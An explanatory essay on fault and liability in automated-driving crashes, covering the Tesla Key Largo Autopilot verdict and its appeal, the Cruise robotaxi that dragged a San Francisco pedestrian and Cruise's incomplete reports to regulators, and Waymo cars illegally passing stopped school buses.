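| | Total loss | Tesla's 33 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Estate of Naibel Benavides Leon | about $59 million | $19.5 million |
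| Together | about $129 million | $42.6 million |

The remaining $86 million or so corresponds to McGee's share, which Tesla does not have to pay. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum and was not a defendant at the trial.

If McGee had been the one suing, he would have recovered nothing in most US states, because he was 67 per cent to blame. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders and bore none of the blame, so McGee's carelessness reduced what Tesla owed them but did not cancel it. A manufacturer can therefore owe nothing or millions for the same design, depending on who is hurt.

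The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. These are meant to punish and deter rather than to compensate for losses, so Tesla's 33 per cent share of the fault does not reduce them. They also require much stronger proof, which in a Florida case about a car's design means clear and convincing evidence of a reckless disregard for life "equivalent to manslaughter". Bloom had let the jury consider them because the NTSB had told Tesla about the danger and Tesla had chosen not to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, although it could have.

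### The ruling of February 2026 and the appeal

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She said the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

Tesla maintains that McGee alone caused the crash and that the car met or exceeded the standards of 2019. It also says that the plaintiffs' lawyers prejudiced the jury with evidence about Musk, other crashes and the handling of the car's data. The plaintiffs maintain that Tesla put a defective system on the road before it was safe, and that the way it designed and advertised Autopilot predictably led to drivers like McGee.

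The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the US Chamber of Commerce and three other associations filed in July in support of Tesla, argues that the verdict punishes the company for offering one safety feature without adding others, and that manufacturers will respond by offering fewer. The worry is reasonable about automatic braking, because the plaintiffs did not identify any car that would have stopped. It is less convincing about the other theories. A geofence or a longer lockout would only have restricted where drivers could use an existing feature and which drivers could use it, and Tesla already told drivers in its manual to observe the restriction on where.

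The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of liability. In February 2025, in Tesla v. Banner, a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash because it considered the system state of the art. Tesla says a federal court applying Florida law must follow that decision. Bloom found Banner different because the court in that case ruled at an early stage, without evidence about what Tesla knew and could have done.

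Tesla also disputes the size of the punitive award. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. If the cap is based on the $42.6 million that Tesla owes in compensatory damages, the limit is about $128 million and the award is too high. If it is based on the whole $129 million loss, the limit is $387 million and the award is well within it. Tesla argues for the lower figure, and says the US Constitution limits the award further, to no more than $42.6 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least apply a three-to-one cap, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report based on coverage by the news site Electrek.

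The parties' supporters were still filing briefs in July 2026. A settlement would end the appeal without a ruling on any of these points, and Tesla has often settled. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that Tesla settled on the eve of trial over the death of a driver named Huang, who died while playing a game on his phone. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported another settlement in September.

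### The missing crash data

The plaintiffs needed the car's records to argue that it had detected the Tahoe, and they had struggled to get them. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it did not have key data from the crash. A hacker working for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from a chip in the car, and Tesla acknowledged that a copy had been on its servers. The plaintiffs also accused the company of preventing the Florida Highway Patrol from obtaining the Autopilot data. At trial, their lawyers presented all this as a cover-up that showed Tesla knew it was at fault.

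Tesla said it had not realised it had the data. In its motion, it called the claim of a cover-up a "false narrative" and stressed that Bloom had rejected the claim that Tesla withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. She had also found that the plaintiffs' case had not suffered, since they had the data by the trial. Tesla therefore argues that the subject is irrelevant to whether the car was defective, and that raising it at trial is a reason for a new one.

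Tesla's argument has some force, because a company can mishandle records of a well-designed car. But if nobody had recovered the data, the plaintiffs would have been left with McGee's memory of looking at the floor, whether Tesla had mishandled the data by mistake or on purpose. The manufacturer of a connected car often holds the best evidence about a crash and is also the most likely defendant, so victims depend on it to search its own servers thoroughly.

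The European Union's new Product Liability Directive deals with this problem directly. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. Injured people must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but the directive helps them in several ways:

- Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets.
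- If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, a claimant who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely can have it presumed.

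The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. In a case like Benavides, a company that said it had no data would risk losing on the question of defect unless it could prove the car was sound, so it would have a strong reason to search again for the data.

The directive also differs in that a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink when a third party, such as a careless driver, helped cause the damage. If a European court found a car like McGee's defective, the bystanders could claim their whole loss from the manufacturer, which would then have to recover the driver's share from him under national law. The bystanders would not receive punitive damages under the directive, and European awards for injury are generally much lower.

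### The accelerator in Katy

Access to data can also clear a manufacturer. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver blamed the car's software, but the NTSB's preliminary report found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

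Both drivers had a foot on the accelerator, but the two crashes raise different questions. McGee pressed his pedal by no more than 20 per cent, and Autopilot kept steering while he looked away, so the question was what the system should do when a driver has partly taken over and stopped paying attention. In Katy, the pedal data contradict the claim that the software drove the car into the house by itself, but they do not explain why the driver pressed the pedal. If the driver mistook it for the brake, for example, it would be worth asking whether the car could have recognised the mistake. A preliminary report does not determine a probable cause, so it is too soon to divide the fault in the Katy crash.

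### How people divide blame between drivers and machines

Juries must divide fault without much guidance, and psychologists have tested how people do this. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, gave people short descriptions of crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and the researchers varied which was human and which was a machine. In some versions, the main driver acted correctly until the second wrongly intervened. In others, the main driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it.

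When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers concluded that the public may underreact to faults in automated cars, and that juries left to set safety standards could set them too low.

Later studies disagree. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers and colleagues, 2022) found that participants put most of the blame on the driver even when they recognised that automation had made the crash harder for him to avoid. *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022) found that people tended to blame the automation and its creators more than the human. The results probably depend on how researchers describe the crash and whether they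 ask about the car or the company behind it.

The Key Largo verdict resembles the experimental result for cases in which both the human and the machine make a mistake. Autopilot was steering, McGee was supposed to supervise, both fell short, and the jury gave McGee twice as much of the blame as Tesla. McGee had behaved very badly, and a careful judge might have chosen similar figures, so the split doesn't prove that the jury was biased. The jurors also knew far more than people who read a paragraph in an experiment. They heard from engineers, saw the car's records and could examine the company's decisions. They also reacted strongly to Tesla's part in the crash, ordering it to pay nearly five times its share of the compensation as punishment.

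The experiments are more worrying for cases with little evidence about the company. Jurors can easily picture the driver's mistake, but they need someone to explain a decision about lockouts or road classes, usually an expert whom the other side is trying to exclude. If jurors decide the driver's share of the fault first and give the manufacturer whatever is left, they may never judge the design itself. A judge could reduce that risk by asking them to decide what each party did wrong, and whether it contributed to the crash, before they discuss percentages.

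## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing 5th Street at Market Street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), and had nobody in it. It ran over her, stopped, and then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet. The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries.

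Most of the public evidence comes from two reports that Cruise (2024) commissioned and published together. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed Cruise's dealings with regulators. Neither firm was asked to review Cruise's wider safety practices.

### From the green light to the final stop

The two cars were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, they drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. The woman stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's when oncoming traffic blocked her way.

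| Seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 before | about 5.5 | She enters the crosswalk |
| 5.3 before | about 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| 2.9 before | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| 0.78 before | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| 0.25 before | 19.1 | The software commands braking and steering |
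| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hits her |
| 1.78 after | 0 | It stops |
| 1.83 after | rising to 7.7 | It moves off again, dragging her |
| 8.8 after | 0 | It stops for good, with a rear wheel on her legs |

### Why the car moved again

The software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute, but it began to lose track of her within a second of the Nissan hitting her. By the time the robotaxi reached her, the software had detected only that something was in the road ahead. The robotaxi braked in response, but too late to slow by more than half a mile per hour before hitting her.

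The car then had to respond to the collision. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), its response depended on who or what was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In some cases the car would stay where it was, and in many others it would pull over out of traffic.

The software located the impact using the woman's last tracked position. She was so low and so close to the bumper that the lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. This triggered a stop in the outermost lane, a milder response than the emergency stop that would have followed a frontal impact.

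The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and drove the car on to find another. According to Exponent, correcting either mistake would probably have kept the car stationary. In Tempe, by contrast, changing any one of Uber's braking rules would have made almost no difference.

Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that makes a further crash less likely. Pulling over is often sensible, because other traffic can hit a car stopped in a live lane, but it is dangerous if someone is under the car. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is clear, including anyone who might be underneath.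 He has no doubt that the dragging made the pedestrian's injuries much worse, while the state regulator said only that it may have caused further injury.

The dragging could have continued for up to 100 feet. It ended sooner because the woman's body kept one wheel from turning at the same rate as the others. The software treated the mismatch as a malfunction and never recognised that a person was under the car.

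### A person under the car, and a person hit beside it

The woman's lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side throughout the dragging. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them. Koopman suggests that Cruise had not trained the software on images of legs protruding from under a car.

Cruise had designed the car to drive away from some collisions even when it might have hit a person, without allowing for the possibility that the person was trapped. This flaw in the domain model was more basic than any weakness in image recognition, though better recognition might have helped. When choosing its response to a collision, the software treated anything other than a motor vehicle or a similarly large object as a possible person, so Exponent concluded that the failure to classify the woman consistently had not affected that response.

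The model also left out the danger from a collision in the next lane. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the software's predictions of their paths were consistent with a collision, but the software checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's path. After the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi held its speed for about a second and then accelerated gently.

Some Cruise staff thought it unreasonable to expect the car to keep track of her in such a case, and one called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that it is quite foreseeable for a car to throw a pedestrian into another lane. Predicting where the pedestrian will land may be impractical, but a car can still slow down when it detects that someone beside it is about to be hit. An ordinary hazard analysis should have led to that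 precaution.

### What the remote staff could do

Cruise had remote assistance contractors in Arizona who intervened only when a car requested help. They did not steer the cars or watch them continuously. After this collision, the car contacted them and sent a three-second video clip with sound, but it did not wait for a reply and was moving again less than two seconds after the impact.

It is unclear when the remote staff connected. Koopman says they did so within five seconds of the impact, while the car was dragging the woman. In a message that Luu reproduces in notes on the report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's chief operating officer said they connected after the car had moved. On either account, the staff, who were in Arizona, connected too late to stop the car from setting off. One operator later described seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps, and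 another recalled that the car was already pulling over. These accounts come from Cruise's interview notes, because Quinn Emanuel could not interview either operator.

The interface gave the remote staff good evidence of a serious collision but no decision to make. Koopman proposes that the car stay still after a collision until a person confirms that it can move. This would have prevented the dragging, as long as the staff looked carefully before confirming. The stopped car would have blocked a lane for a short time, but the emergency services would probably have closed the lane anyway after a collision with a person.

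Cruise also made poor use of what the remote staff knew. There is no sign that anyone at the company or its contractors called the emergency services, although a bystander called within two minutes. Cruise's incident team labelled the collision minor and did not upgrade it until 11:31 p.m. The company did not interview the remote staff until 10 October.

### What Cruise had tested

The public record does not establish whether Cruise had ever tested for a car moving again after hitting a pedestrian. After the crash, its engineers spent about three weeks searching old driving data and simulating similar collisions. They estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

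Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles. At the estimated rates, the expected number of such collisions in that distance was between

5 / 100 = 0.05 and 5 / 10 = 0.5,

so the chance of at least one was between about 5 and 39 per cent. Cruise could easily have driven that far without discovering the fault, which is why mileage alone was a poor test of what its cars did after a crash. Simulations and trials with dummies could have covered many positions of a fallen pedestrian without waiting for a real one.

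The affected software had been in use since October 2021. Within a month of the crash, Cruise had an update that it said would have kept the car stationary. As with Uber's repairs, the engineers knew which accident to prevent when they wrote the update. But the software already had an option to stay still, so a safer rule would not have required new technology.

### The decision to remove the safety driver

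Cruise began carrying passengers without a safety driver in San Francisco in September 2021. By the summer of 2023, the city's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting emergency scenes. In August, a week after the state let Cruise charge the general public for rides, a Cruise car failed to yield to a fire engine and collided with it. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then limited how many cars Cruise could operate. Cruise kept to the limit but continued with its plans to expand to other cities.

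Koopman thinks these incidents were ample warning that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early. They were good evidence that the cars handled unusual situations badly, though none that he describes involved a trapped pedestrian. They may also have encouraged the wrong remedy. He suggests that Cruise might have made its cars pull over so readily because people had criticised them for blocking traffic, but the published reports do not give the reason for this behaviour.

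Preventing the dragging would have required much less vigilance than preventing the collision. Even a safety driver looking at a phone, as in the Uber crash, would probably have noticed the impact, and would have had nearly two seconds to press the brake before the car set off again.

The crash had shown that the risk was real. By the next day, engineers were asking whether Cruise should ground the fleet until it had a quick repair. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer refused, citing the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The cars stayed on the road for another three weeks.

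If the cars drove half a million miles in that time, the later estimate implies a 0.5 to 5 per cent chance that the fault would cause another such collision. Vogt did not have this estimate when he made the decision, so he could not have used it to judge the risk tolerable. Cruise could also have reduced the risk without grounding the fleet, by putting safety drivers back in the cars or, if the software allowed it, making the cars stay still after every collision.

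### Could the robotaxi have avoided hitting her?

Exponent attributed the robotaxi's collision with the woman to the Nissan and concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. Koopman accepts that the Nissan's driver behaved badly but thinks the robotaxi missed several chances. It more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because its software predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. It did not slow down when a collision beside it became likely, or when that collision happened. After she landed in its lane, it took about half a second to command braking.

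California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care, and to slow down or take other action as necessary for the pedestrian's safety. Koopman reads this as a duty to slow down and says the robotaxi appears to have broken it. Cruise could argue from the wording that slowing down wasn't necessary, since the woman had left the robotaxi's lane well before the vehicle reached the crosswalk. But a more cautious approach would have left more time to respond to a surprise.

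Exponent's own figures support Koopman on the later chances to avoid the robotaxi's collision with the pedestrian. The firm calculated that the car could have avoided her completely if the software had called for braking the moment she landed. No real system responds instantly, but the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds earlier, when the robotaxi was about 23 metres from the point where it would run her over and needed less than 7 metres to stop. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the robotaxi's collision with her might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the calculation unless the redacted pages explain it.

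The comparison with a human driver has a similar weakness. Exponent assumed that people take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a halt. The total is at least 3.1 seconds, and only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts. But a braking car takes longer to cover the same ground, so the driver had only to start braking 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi's actual impact. That left

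2.9 − 0.78 = 2.12 seconds

to react. The quickest drivers in Exponent's range could therefore have stopped in time if they had noticed the Nissan hit her. Most would still have hit her, though some of them at a lower speed.

Using a human driver as the standard is also debatable. Koopman objects that Exponent moves between several standards, crediting the robotaxi with predictions good enough to justify accelerating towards a pedestrian, but elsewhere excusing it because a person could not have reacted in time. Companies promote robotaxis partly for their sensors and quick reactions. If the software can detect a collision in the next lane sooner than a person can, it is reasonable to expect it to respond sooner.

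When it dragged the pedestrian, Cruise's car did worse than an alert human driver would have. Exponent found that such a driver would have known that the car had hit something and "would not have continued driving without further investigating". This comparison is the firmest basis for finding Cruise at fault.

The police report cited both the Nissan's driver and the pedestrian for traffic violations and found the driver most at fault. Quinn Emanuel was right that the crash would not have happened without that driver. But the driver had no part in deciding that a robotaxi should pull over after a collision. Investigators can hold the driver mainly responsible for the first two impacts and Cruise for the dragging.

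### Investigations that the company paid for

Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel the day after the DMV suspended its permits. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It did not interview the regulators or several contractors who had been at the scene, some of whom declined to talk after Cruise had laid them off. Exponent, which Stanford CIS (2024) describes as a firm known for working with defendants, relied on Cruise's data and explanations, and much of its report is redacted.

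Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present the most favourable picture possible. That is sensible for their judgements, such as whether the collision was avoidable or whether anyone meant to deceive, but it matters less for facts that embarrassed Cruise, such as the mislabelled map, the visible legs and the refusal to ground the fleet. Tesla's opponents in the Key Largo case had to recover crash data from a chip, whereas Cruise had its video within hours and eventually published a detailed account. But no outside body chose the questions, and the commissioned reports leave out the subjects that would best explain the design, including Cruise's risk analysis and testing.

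### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise's response to the crash did not injure the woman, and different people were responsible for it. At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, Matt Wood, an engineering director, told colleagues in a chat that the car had driven on after stopping, apparently with the woman underneath. Staff discussed the dragging at a 6 a.m. meeting attended by more than 100 people. Before a briefing for NHTSA, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the car's movement after stopping the "biggest issue".

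Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging to any of the officials they met that day. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and answer questions, but Wood's home internet connection kept interrupting the video.

| Audience | 3 October | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Interrupted video; full copy that afternoon; written report without the dragging | Second report, on 11 October, also without it; a full account on 3 November |
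| California DMV | Video that, by the DMV's account, ended at the first stop | Full video on 13 October |
| City police, fire and transport officials | Full video; they noticed the dragging and asked about it | |
| Journalists | Clip that ended before the robotaxi hit her; a statement that it had stopped immediately | Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October, citing a city politician |

Cruise kept giving journalists the false statement for hours after its leaders knew about the dragging. Executives were preoccupied with correcting early news reports that had blamed the robotaxi without mentioning the Nissan. They decided not to revise their own account, partly because they feared another round of bad publicity.

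The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Some of the people who briefed officials had not watched the full video. Cruise had left the written reports to a paralegal, and according to the firm, nobody told the paralegal to add the dragging. It would be unfair to put much of the blame on the paralegal because, as Koopman points out, the deputy general counsel and the communications director had approved a draft that left it out. The firm placed the main responsibility on senior lawyers and government-affairs staff.

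The firm did not find that anyone had set out to mislead the regulators. Its best evidence was that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on the same day, which makes a coordinated plan to hide the dragging unlikely. But that does not explain why everyone stayed silent when the video froze. Two senior employees were relieved that the DMV had not noticed, so employees may have taken advantage of a misunderstanding they had not planned.

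### The suspension and the penalties

On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless testing permit for two separate reasons (California DMV, 2023). The manoeuvre suggested that the cars might not respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and Cruise had failed to disclose it. The DMV suspended the permit for Cruise's public service on the same day. Koopman thinks the suspension was arguably more a reaction to the failure to disclose than to the crash. But the DMV treated the manoeuvre as a sufficient reason in itself, so disclosure might not have prevented the suspensions. It would have let the DMV consider the danger three weeks earlier, while cars with the same software were still on the road.

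The federal penalties dealt only with the reporting. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise paid $1.5 million and accepted at least two years of closer supervision. In November 2024, it also resolved a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine and a safety compliance programme, and prosecutors deferred the case for three years. Cruise also accepted responsibility for the charge, going further than its own law firm had.

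The injury led to a private settlement, reportedly of between $8 million and $12 million, so no court examined the design. Fortune (2024) reported that GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of Cruise's staff. NHTSA had opened a broader investigation into whether the cars took enough care around pedestrians, and it reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts between the cars and pedestrians, including five collisions. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency closed the investigation in January 2025 because Cruise had recalled the software and ceased operations.

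## Waymo's robotaxis and the stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while children are getting on or off. The bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the driver's side. From the autumn of 2025, driverless taxis run by Alphabet's company Waymo repeatedly drove past buses showing both signals. The cars hit nobody, so investigators can't start from an injury, as they could in Tempe or San Francisco. They have to judge Waymo by the risk it took and how it responded as warnings accumulated.

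### From Atlanta to Austin

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right-hand side of a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove round the front of the bus and down its left side while students were getting off on the right. Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. From the right, the car may well have been unable to see a stop arm on the left of the bus, but a careful driver would have known to wait after seeing children get off a school bus that was blocking the exit.

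A phone video of the event spread online, and NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

The video also prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check its own footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district's bus drivers had reported nothing, but all its buses had been fitted with cameras in 2016. By October, the cameras had recorded 12 illegal passes by Waymo cars.

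| Date | Event | What Waymo knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A car passes a bus in Atlanta | Its monitoring picked up a pass that day, which it later counted as the first from a software fault |
| October | NHTSA opens its inquiry; Austin complains of 12 passes | Engineers looked into a rise in passes and found the fault |
| 30 October | | A safety committee ordered an urgent software update |
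| 5 November | | It began installing the update and wrote to reassure Austin |
| 14 November | In Austin, a car sets off while a student who has just crossed in front of it is still in the road | It was still installing the update |
| 17 November | | It finished installing the update |
| 20 November | Austin reports 19 passes and asks Waymo to stop running at school hours | It refused |
| 1 December | A car in Austin passes another bus | Every affected car now had the update |
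| 2 to 10 December | | It decided on a recall, announced it and filed it, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 19 December | A car in Austin passes a bus as a child prepares to cross | It had declared the fault repaired |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Two more passes in Austin | It still maintained that its cars did better than human drivers around buses |
| 23 January | The NTSB opens an investigation | It became a party to the investigation |

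Austin ISD complained in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that five of the 19 passes had come after Waymo's letter of 5 November, and concluded that the update was not working. But the latest of the 19 passes happened on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the update, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. In that case Waymo's mistake was to reassure the district too early. The pass on 1 December is much stronger evidence against the update because it happened after the installation was finished. The district's police chief said in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* that the bus had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute.

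### Why the cars drove on

In its defect report to the regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), Waymo traced the passes to a feature meant to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. If the software calculated that a stopped Waymo car might be holding up a bus, it moved the car on. The feature had existed for some time without causing this problem. Then a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and drove the car past the bus.

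The domain model therefore contained a correct rule for stopping and a sensible rule for making way, but the software applied the rule for making way to school buses with their stop arms out, which were not waiting for anyone to move. Waymo's update made staying stopped take priority over making way.

A change to one part of the software broke behaviour that had been correct, which is the kind of fault regression tests are meant to catch. Waymo did not say in the recall report how it had tested the August release. Its monitoring detected the rise in passes of stopped school buses within weeks, sooner than Uber or Cruise discovered their faults, but those passes had already happened on public roads, near children.

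The explanation covers only cars that slowed or stopped and then set off again. Some of Austin's videos show cars passing the first of a bus's two stop arms before braking alongside it. The district's transport director complained in School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* that some cars did not stop at all on the approach. According to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, Atlanta's schools began their count of nine passes in May 2025. The faulty release came three months later. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the passes recorded by Austin's cameras alone. Part of the problem probably had another cause, perhaps a failure to recognise the bus's signals.

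### The request to stop at school hours

On 20 November, the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked on NHTSA's behalf whether Waymo would comply and whether it planned a recall.

Waymo refused to stop and, according to Reuters' *US probes reports Waymo self-driving cars illegally passed school buses 19 times* (2025), did not answer when asked why. Its other statements suggest that it thought the problem was solved. It had told the Austin station KXAN that the update had meaningfully improved performance. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that when Waymo announced the recall on 5 December, it said its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations.

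That position was defensible on 20 November, because no passes after the installation were known yet. It became harder to defend on 1 December and with each of the next three passes. Waymo kept its service running based on an optimistic estimate of how well a safeguard worked, as the FAA had done when it let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash.

The precaution the district asked for was a heavy burden because it covered more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. But Waymo had less burdensome options. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the company could have put safety drivers in the cars, or used the apps that track school buses to keep its cars away from them.

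Waymo accepted restrictions of this kind over other hazards. In the spring of 2026, it found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, and it tightened its weather limits while it worked on a remedy (NHTSA, 2026). In June, it restricted freeway driving until it had a software update because its cars might enter closed construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo knew it had no remedy in either case, but it believed it had one for the school buses, and it kept believing this after the cameras had recorded evidence against it. An investigator should therefore ask who at Waymo reviewed the December passes, and whether that person had the authority to restrict the service.

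### The question sent to Michigan

The most closely documented pass took place at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The road has two lanes in each direction and a turning lane, with no divider. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the preliminary account in case HWY26FH007, gives these events:

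1. An empty Waymo car, travelling in the opposite direction to the bus, was the first vehicle to stop for it.
2. Three cars going the same way as the bus overtook it in the next lane.
3. The Waymo car's software sent a remote assistance worker the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo car.
5. The worker, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
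6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

The NTSB called the information in this account preliminary and said it was still determining the probable cause. On 5 March, two days after the NTSB published it, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, presented human error as a finding that the NTSB had not made. Shepardson's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) says the other cars' passing "prompted" the Waymo to ask for help, but the NTSB gave only the order of events.

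The worker's wrong answer was a human error, and it passes the counterfactual test, since a "Yes" would presumably have kept the car where it was. But the error could do harm only because Waymo had built a system that needed the worker's answer and acted on it.

*Why did the car need to request help?* The bus had strobing red lights and two extended stop arms, and the car had already stopped, so the software had detected something that called for caution. Waymo's logs should show the source of the uncertainty. Flashing lights can be difficult for a camera because they may be dark in any single frame. Waymo later worked with the district to collect data on different light patterns, according to The Independent, which suggests that the company suspected a weakness there. The passing cars may also have lowered the software's confidence, if it uses other drivers' behaviour as evidence about the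 bus. That would be a bad rule at a school bus, where the law requires a driver to stop even if others don't.

The November update required the software to stay stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. It could not help when it was unclear whether either signal was active, and once the worker had answered "No", the requirement no longer applied.

*What could the worker see?* The NTSB has not said whether the worker had live video or still pictures, from which cameras, or for how long. A still picture might have caught the bus's lamps between flashes, and a passing car might have hidden the stop arms. If the screen clearly showed a stop arm, the worker was careless or badly trained. Otherwise, the screen's designers expected the worker to make a judgement without the necessary evidence. Cruise's remote staff, by contrast, had good evidence of a collision but no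 decision to make.

*How was the question worded?* The prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could mean either "not a school bus" or "a school bus with its signals off". It did not mention the stop arm or indicate that the car would pass the bus if the worker answered "No". A clearer prompt might have been "Can you see flashing red lights or a stop arm? If you answer no, the car will pass the bus." The worker should also have been able to answer "I can't tell", and the car should then have waited.

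*Should one answer override the car's own sensing?* Suppose the car's sensors put the chance that a bus is loading at 90 per cent, and workers answer wrongly one time in 50. After a "No", the chance that the bus is loading is still

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16.

A car that then drives on will illegally pass a loading bus about once in every six such cases. If a second worker independently answered "No", the chance would fall below half a per cent, although two people looking at the same poor picture could easily make the same mistake. If the sensor evidence had been evenly balanced beforehand, a single "No" would reduce the chance to 2 per cent. The right weight for the answer therefore depends on how sure the software already was and how much harm each mistake could do. Waiting too long for a bus with its signals off delays some traffic, while passing one that is loading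 could kill a child.

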